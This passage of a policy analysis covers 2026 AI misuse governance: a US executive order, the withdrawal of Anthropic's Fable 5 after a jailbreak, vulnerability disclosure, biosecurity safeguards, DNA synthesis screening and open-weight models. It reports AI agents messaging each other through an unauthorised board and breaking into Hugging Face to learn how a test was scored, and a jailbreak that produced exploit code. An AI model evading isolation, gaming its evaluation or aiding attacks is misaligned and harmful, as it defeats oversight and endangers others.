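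The trigger is therefore a measured ability instead of training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that such triggers give developers a reason not to test their models. Government testing reduces that problem, at least for developers that take part. But when the process is classified, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat similar models alike.

The order also contains use-based measures. It directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and directs agencies to strengthen their own defences and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities with theirs. A clearinghouse led by the Treasury would coordinate efforts to find flaws and distribute repairs. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes the aim as letting defenders find and fix critical flaws faster than adversaries can exploit them, and expects that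 to be difficult.

The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the order could not lawfully have created one, because it cites no statute authorizing one and Congress had not passed a new law.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards. Its classifiers blocked dangerous requests and, as a safety margin, many that were probably harmless.

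Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to get round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models the company tried could reproduce the exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no help that was not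 already available from other models.

Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and the government did not publish its own evidence. The tests also show only what this particular jailbreak exposed. An official who had just learned that Fable's safeguards could fail might reasonably have worried about the next failure, because Anthropic considered the underlying model too dangerous to release without safeguards. However, Anthropic reports that testers spent thousands of hours on Fable before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

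The legal basis was new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two powers. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

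Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence might use them. But they found no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreign person in every country, whatever the purpose. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's powers.

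On 26 June the government let some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models four days later. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported Fable's return on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

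Before the controls ended, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, and attackers could get that help from publicly available models without any jailbreak. The classifier may therefore have done more to settle the dispute than to stop attackers.

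### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June but instead gave it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested the restriction. The concern was evidently hacking again, since OpenAI described the restriction as temporary while it worked with officials on the framework in the June order.

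The government did not publicly use any formal power over OpenAI. But the company had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes OpenAI as acting under pressure from the administration. On 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

### What defenders gained

Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5. The partners found 10,000 serious flaws, which shows that they spent most of that time searching. The number of flaws repaired is harder to determine, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software without telling outsiders.

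The open-source part of the work is more visible. Anthropic looks for flaws in free software that other people maintain, reports some of them to the maintainers and publishes a ledger of the results. The security firm VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings by early November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). The same review found 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

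Only 217 of the 37,966 findings (0.6%) had been fixed, but that rate is unfair to the maintainers because it includes flaws they hadn't been told about. Of the 5,083 findings that were either fixed or reported but unfixed, about 4% were fixed. Many of the reports were also recent. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only 2,096 reported but unfixed flaws in the ledger in early September, so more than half of the November backlog had been added within two months. Even so, fixes rose by just 15 in that time, while findings rose by nearly 12,000.

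Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's review against Anthropic's figures and thought only part of the criticism held up. The ledger leaves out what the partners repair in their own products, which may be most of the benefit. One sign of this is that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026 (Krebs on Security, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*), more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. Microsoft had access to Mythos as a Glasswing partner, but it also uses other models, so the figure can't show how much the head start contributed.

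The number of known security flaws has risen everywhere. The technology site Clubic (2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reports more than 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so on these figures the number of exploited flaws would have doubled too, from roughly 700 to 1,400.

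The low share also means that most repairs prevent no attack, but a few prevent serious ones. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of two that attackers had exploited. This could mean that Anthropic tends to find flaws that attackers don't care about, or that defenders fixed the others before attackers could exploit them.

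### Why finding outran fixing

A model can scan code day and night, and a company can buy more computing power to scan more. The later steps depend on people. Someone has to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, and the software's maintainer has to understand it, write a fix and check that the fix breaks nothing else. Users then have to install the new version. Until they do, a published fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw is.

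Anthropic's models flagged suspected flaws in open-source software faster than its staff could confirm them. In six months, the models produced over 29,000 suspected flaws, and staff reviewed about 6,000 by hand, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). At that rate of about 1,000 a month, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would have taken almost two more years, even if the scanning had stopped.

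In October Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects that sign up. VulnCheck objects that the service shifts the work of confirming findings to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are correct. Part of the difference may come from what each side counts, since a report can describe a real bug that poses no security risk, but maintainers have to read it either way. A project with too few people can decline the scans, though an attacker with a similar model could still scan its code.

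Wider access to the models will uncover more bugs without adding maintainers to fix them. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its verification programme for security professionals, creating three levels of access. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still see repair as the bottleneck. The Council on Foreign Relations makes the same point about open-source projects and poorly funded infrastructure. For both, money for maintainers would probably help more than delaying a model's release by another month, as would the executive order's clearinghouse if it works.

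A longer delay would also help only until another model caught up. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that freely available models had already caught up.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Release controls apply when a developer offers a model to others, but a model can do harm before then. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while the company was still testing their hacking ability internally.

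METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through a message board OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test rather than to steal the answers.

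The June order would not have prevented this, because its 30 days of government access are tied to a planned release, and a developer can run a model internally for months without planning to release it. Restricting GPT-5.6 to vetted customers also did not limit what OpenAI did with its own models. The problem was not confined to OpenAI. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes Anthropic's systems launching cyberattacks from inside the UK AI Security Institute's test environments.

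California's November lawsuit against OpenAI instead concerns the company's conduct. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. If the state can prove recklessness, the case would count as misuse in the wide sense, with OpenAI as the user. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and outsiders may never hear of incidents that have no victim to report them. At a panel on such failures, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI said that voluntary reports from AI companies had proved insufficient. Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, the ability to investigate serious cases, and more visibility into how companies use their models internally.

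### Nineteen days without Fable

The June withdrawal of Fable lasted 19 days, and Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them had had it for only three days and could go back to Anthropic's older models, so the interruption probably did less damage than it would have a few months later. It was still serious for businesses, which learned that a model could disappear within hours because of a letter they weren't allowed to read. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone.

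The order also harmed the defenders that the government wanted to help. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, while attackers could still use every other model. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe worries about start-ups, companies outside the AI industry and independent researchers, who also develop defences but are less likely to be on a list of trusted partners.

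The safeguards in place after 1 July may be worth having, but they still burden honest users every day. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to help it investigate jailbreaks, a policy that it admits has done it some harm with customers.

### Voluntary testing or licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case that the United States now licenses AI models without admitting it. He argues that several steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. A developer shows its model to the government, the government decides who may use it first, and the developer waits for approval before a general release. OpenAI could in theory have refused to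 follow this process, but it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had reached much the same conclusion by 26 June. Agreement across the political divide makes the complaint harder to dismiss as partisan, though it doesn't prove the complaint is right. The government's actions also support the complaint. It removed one company's models from the market and, within a month, reportedly gave another company permission to launch.

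The system is hard to judge because the administration did not publish the voluntary framework, which it reportedly finished in early August. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, lists what remained unknown in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The administration was still refusing to release information in early November, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026). Conner fears that a president could abuse unpublished rules and gives two hypothetical cases: giving a political party early access to a powerful model, and delaying a company whose competitor the president's family had invested in.

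Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June order had less to do with the model than with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The treatment of GPT-5.6 is some evidence against that, because it shows that officials also worried about OpenAI, which they were on good terms with. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received a legal order.

The administration defends the programme as voluntary and says the order rules out mandatory licensing. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the country's lead in AI. There is also a practical case for acting fast, because waiting for Congress to pass a law would have been reckless if the Amazon report had revealed a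 way to unlock everything Mythos could do. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that its action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

In another Lawfare article, *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026) warn that "cybersecurity" can substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. The June order is a good example. Fable's underlying model was dangerous in the wrong hands, but that did not show how much the jailbreak added to the danger, why Canadian lawyers should lose access, or who should decide.

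Anthropic has proposed a scale that would at least require people to answer the first of these questions. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell AI, so a regulator would need to check their scores.

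Members of Congress disagree about who should have the power to stop a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the secretary of homeland security. A bill from Senator John Kennedy, which the Senate blocked in September, would have left it with private actors. The FRONTIER Act would rely on the Commerce Department and independent auditors. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily if the government disclosed the restriction and the developer could challenge it in court. Under such rules, officials would have had to defend their reading of the Amazon report before a judge, who could have asked why eight other models that could write the same code were still on sale.

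## Biological weapons: model safeguards and DNA synthesis screening

Biological weapons give the best reason to restrict what a model can do before anyone has done harm with it. Software companies can repair a flaw after an attack, and banks can refund a fraud victim, but nobody can reverse a pandemic. One successful biological attack could kill millions of people, and no attacker or AI company would have enough money to compensate their families. The threat of prison also does little to deter an attacker who doesn't expect to survive.

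The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, treats a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as still to come, but notes that frontier developers and government AI institutes now consider one credible. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026), Anthropic said in September that it had blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons. A blocked request doesn't show whether the user could have built a weapon.

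The main fear is that AI will give many more people the skill to engineer a pandemic virus. ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), an advocacy group's briefing, estimates that about 100,000 people worldwide already can. If one person in a million wanted to start a pandemic, a group of that size would probably contain nobody who did, while a group of 10 million would contain about ten.

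Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody acquires a biological weapon with its model's help. If that weapon killed 10 million people, releasing the model would cause 1,000 deaths on average (0.0001 × 10,000,000). But nobody can measure a risk that small. If the true increase were a hundred times smaller, the average would be ten deaths, and a safeguard that delayed a useful vaccine could do more harm than it prevented. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies base their decisions mainly on a model's capabilities, which are easier to test, and use estimates of risk to help set the capability thresholds.

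### How Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for the first time, to its new model Claude Opus 4. Under the policy Anthropic already had in place, a model would cross the ASL-3 threshold if it could substantially help people with a basic technical background get, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background.

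In the evaluations that followed, Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the tasks that Anthropic uses as proxies for weapons work. Some outside testers told the company that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

These results didn't prove that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the policy also required the stronger protections if the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for them, so it launched Opus 4 with ASL-3 in place and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed they weren't needed. This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, which makes sense when the harm is too severe to learn about by experience.

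The last step was to build the safeguards, mainly classifiers that can stop an answer while the model is writing it. To train them, Anthropic sorted uses into three groups (prohibited, acceptable but close to dangerous, and clearly acceptable) and had AI generate examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Slower systems check conversations afterwards for anything the classifiers missed, and the company pays outsiders who report jailbreaks. It aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of learning about a new jailbreak.

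Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks because developing weapons takes a long time and is prone to failure, so an attacker would need reliable help many times. It did not design the safeguards to hide single facts that anyone can look up.

ASL-3 also covers theft, since a thief who copied the model could run it without any classifiers. Anthropic uses more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the model's parameters. It also limits how fast data can leave its secure systems. If a model took up two terabytes and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, copying it out would take more than two days, which would give security staff time to notice. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that it amended a footnote that same month to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard. Earlier, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly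 sophisticated insiders working for a state.

A safeguard can also fail because it is not running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an 11-month gap in which the biological classifiers did not cover 133 million exchanges with contractors. Most probably had nothing to do with biology, and a company can identify its contractors more easily than its anonymous users. Still, Anthropic revised its February risk assessment for the worse because of the gap. The public knows about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it in a type of report it began publishing under its 2026 policy.

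### Three company frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, has been in force since 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The company now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, judges that the model behind both products has reached CB-1 but falls short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Sixteen months earlier, the company had not concluded that a model had reached a level like CB-1, only that it could not rule this out.

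OpenAI also has two levels. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as the ability to create new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is developing a Critical one. It first announced biological safeguards of this kind in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which it decided to treat as High (OpenAI, *ChatGPT agent System Card*). In August 2026 it promised to revise the framework, mainly because of hacking and the behaviour of its own agents (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

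Google DeepMind's framework centres on "critical capability levels". Version 3.1, from April 2026, added a second kind of level for the company to track in some areas. The newsletter Frontier Risk, in its review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement but finds that it still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

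All three companies write their own thresholds, choose the tests and decide whether their models have passed, and they can rewrite their policies when these become inconvenient. GovAI worries that other developers will use Anthropic's February rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, although it would rather companies be honest about their constraints than make promises they won't keep.

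Outside testers can catch some mistakes. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release in November. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio reported that an early version, with its classifiers switched off, rarely refused to help in a test about evading the checks on DNA orders. Previous models had always refused. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every time. When switched on, the classifiers had blocked these requests throughout, so ordinary users would not have got help, but the early version would rarely have refused anyone who jailbroke the classifiers. OpenAI chose which testers to invite and made the correction voluntarily.

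### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A capability threshold is useful only if tests can show how much a model helps a real person. Researchers call this uplift, the improvement over what the person could do with other available tools. They measure it by giving one group a model and the internet and another group only the internet, then comparing the results.

Developers' own trials are weak evidence about laboratory work. In most published studies with human participants, people had to find information or write a plan. The few studies that involved practical work, including one by Anthropic, were short or had ten or fewer participants, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

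Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, all participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, where they worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled making a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

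The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If three more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.38.

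The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work was far harder than they or the experts they consulted expected. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The lack of a significant difference in the main outcome does not rule out uplift, and other results suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. They also got further through the individual steps. After seeing the data, the team devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

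The trial also didn't require participants to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so success in it would not show that someone could make a weapon. But an attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks or get help from other people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two funders. The funders had no authority over the design, and the team registered its plan in advance, which reduces the room for bias.

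### Written tests and newer models

Written tests suggest a far greater danger. SecureBio reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its classifiers off, scored about 61% on a test of practical virology questions, compared with 21.6% for human experts. The model's score excludes questions it refused to answer, so it measures knowledge rather than what an ordinary user can get.

A person who has an expert's answers still has to do the laboratory work. Specialists write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, the models often gave incorrect information on one of the core tasks. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better on the one task where the team could check this.

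*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices at a computer rather than in a laboratory. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, and 47 with technical training did programming tasks. Such a study is quicker and safer than a laboratory trial, but it can only show whether AI helps novices reach the right answer, not whether they could do the work in a laboratory.

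Newer models make the laboratory result less relevant to today's risk. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came out only about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues published the results six months after the trial and warned against treating them as a worst-case estimate. Anthropic then released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. A new eight-week trial would probably also be out of date by the time its results were published.

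Novices using better models may still face the same practical difficulties, so the models' higher scores don't prove that novices can now succeed. But machines could take over some of the manual work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow Astra could carry out on its own. If automated laboratories become easy to hire, practical skill will matter less, and a trial in which people do everything by hand will understate the danger.

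### What safeguards cost biologists

Biologists studying a disease need much of the same knowledge as someone trying to spread it. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests, to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5 still refused dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, so researchers in those fields gained least from the change.

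Both companies let people they trust bypass the safeguards. Biomedical organisations can apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI has a similar programme that gives vetted developers and US government partners a specialised biology model (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). Like Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals, such vetting favours established institutions. Under Anthropic's original ASL-3 rules, applicants needed an existing relationship with the company and a record of following its policies, which a new laboratory or a student would not have.

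### Checking DNA orders

A person who gets dangerous advice from an AI model still needs physical materials, often including synthetic DNA. Customers order it by sending the sequence they want to a commercial supplier, which posts them the DNA. The supplier can stop an order regardless of whether the customer used Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook.

To screen an order, a DNA supplier uses software to compare the sequence with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks who the customer is. Some legitimate laboratories need sequences on the list, for instance to develop vaccines, so when an order matches, the supplier should ask about the customer and the purpose instead of automatically refusing. Most customers never order anything on the list, so screening burdens far fewer people than a classifier that reads every biology question does.

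Screening works best when an order resembles a sequence already on the list. In October 2025, researchers led by a team at Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite the sequences of harmful proteins so that some screening software missed them. They worked with the software's makers on an update that caught many more of the redesigned sequences, but not all. The researchers tested the sequences only on computers, so the study doesn't show how many of the proteins would have worked. An attacker would need skill and laboratory time to find out.

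The finding gives suppliers a reason to rely less on the sequence alone, because AI can change what an order looks like. Suppliers can still ask who wants the order and why. The finding also links model safeguards to DNA synthesis screening. A model that helped people evade screening would weaken a protection outside the AI company's control, so SecureBio tests whether models will do this.

Customers can also split an order among suppliers to evade screening. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion piece, warns that AI could help someone divide a dangerous design into parts that look harmless separately. AI companies have the same problem when an attacker spreads requests over several models. Suppliers could detect split orders by comparing their records, but those records contain customers' unpublished research, so suppliers would need a way to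 compare them without revealing the sequences.

### Where screening is compulsory

US law does not generally require DNA suppliers to screen orders. A 2024 federal framework covers purchases made with federal research money, and a May 2025 executive order told officials to add enforcement and to plan for buyers without federal funding, as AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains. A privately funded buyer can still choose a supplier that doesn't screen. The head of Twist Bioscience, a large supplier, says most companies in the industry are "good actors" but some are not, according to ARI.

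The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would close much of this gap. It directs the Commerce Department to write binding rules requiring suppliers to screen orders, verify customers' identities, support the detection of split orders and undergo audits. Maximum penalties would be $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, according to PolicyRisk's summary. The senators introduced the bill on 29 January, and the American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation, listed no further action as of April. California has considered a similar bill, AB 1864.

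The Counterfactual's *AI Can Already Evade DNA Synthesis Screening* (2026) objects that the Senate bill doesn't address sequences redesigned by AI. That is a good reason to improve the bill rather than delay it, because a supplier that doesn't screen will miss even unaltered sequences.

Other governments have moved in the same direction. Britain's October 2024 guidance asked suppliers to screen orders but did not require it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening by law across the EU. Differences between countries matter because suppliers ship abroad. Screening by suppliers with 90% of the market doesn't stop 90% of attackers, because an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

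### Using both measures

If model safeguards stopped nine in ten would-be attackers and screening stopped nine in ten of the rest, only one in 100 would get past both. In practice, the two measures would often fail together, because someone who can find and run an unprotected model is also more likely to find a careless DNA supplier. The combination works best against people with little skill, who are also the people AI is most likely to help.

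Legally requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders is more urgent than legally requiring safeguards on AI models, since leading AI companies already have safeguards while a DNA supplier can still legally skip the checks. A screening law would add little work for responsible suppliers and would stop careless ones from undercutting them on price. But screening can't replace model safeguards, because it doesn't address chemical weapons or biological attacks that don't require ordering DNA. It also comes late in a plan that an AI company might have noticed months earlier.

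AI companies can't apply their safeguards to every model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite experiments in which researchers removed the safety training from open-weight models for a few hundred dollars or less. If an attacker uses such a model, the DNA supplier may be the first company with a chance to refuse to help.

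## Open-weight models and the spread of withheld capabilities

Safeguards on one AI model do little good if an attacker can get an equally capable model without them. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview has the same weakness. Once another developer publishes the weights of a model that is as good at hacking, anyone with enough computing power can run it. The value of a control on model capabilities therefore depends on how long other developers take to catch up.

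### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes two kinds of target for AI policy. A frontier target moves as the best models improve. For example, a government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing can watch the few companies that can afford the largest training runs. A fixed-capability target is a particular level of skill, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid, and stays the same as better models appear.

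Preventing misuse usually means restricting a fixed capability, because an attacker whose model is good enough doesn't need the best one. That is hard to do for long, since training methods and chips keep improving. If a capability costs *C* to reach today and the cost falls by a factor of *r* every year, the cost after *t* years is

*C* ÷ *r*^*t*

If the cost of a capability falls by two-thirds each year, one that costs $100 million today will cost about $1.2 million in four years ($100 million ÷ 3⁴).

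The cost of matching GPT-3 fell roughly threefold a year between 2020 and 2022, and data from Epoch AI on newer models suggest a similar rate. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later, took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and scored higher on Epoch AI's index of general ability. The compute needed to match GPT-4 therefore fell at least 6.4-fold, or about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train could be matched for $1.6 million four years later.

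The cost probably fell faster than this, because DeepSeek-V3 was the better model and each operation also became cheaper. If the cost fell fivefold a year, the $100 million would shrink to $160,000. The comparison is rough, though, because the two models came from different companies, and it is unclear how much of the saving other developers could achieve.

Most attackers will never train a large model. They can wait for a developer to publish one and pay only to run it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared running costs in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28 at advertised prices.

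### The adaptation buffer

Toner accepts that dangerous capabilities will spread and asks what people can do in the time before that happens, which she calls the adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do, usually because a frontier model can already do it. It ends when models with the same capability are widely available.

Defenders can use that time to prepare for a specific threat. Toner suggests preparing for AI-assisted hacking by helping operators of critical infrastructure change their security practices, building the best models into security software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biological weapons, her suggestions include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses. She offers these as examples, since she is not an expert in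 either field.

Toner supports short delays in releasing models, which can make the buffer end later, and better tests, which can make it begin earlier by revealing a dangerous skill while it is still developing. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

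The buffer can also be wasted. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. Screening DNA orders is one of the most obvious ways to prepare, but US law still doesn't generally require suppliers to do it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest overall measurement of how far open models trail closed ones. Raschka counts the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high as the open model on an index of many tests. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

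Other measurements cover particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects Epoch's results on hacking and on visual reasoning, and the visual reasoning test used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. AISI tested short hacking tasks and long attacks on simulated company networks. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Z.ai's earlier model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

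| What the tests measured | Period (2026) | How far behind the best open model was | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | December | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability | January to May | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General ability | June | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Short hacking tasks | July | 4 months | AISI |
| Long simulated attacks | July | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, several tests combined | October | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
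| Visual and spatial reasoning | September | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

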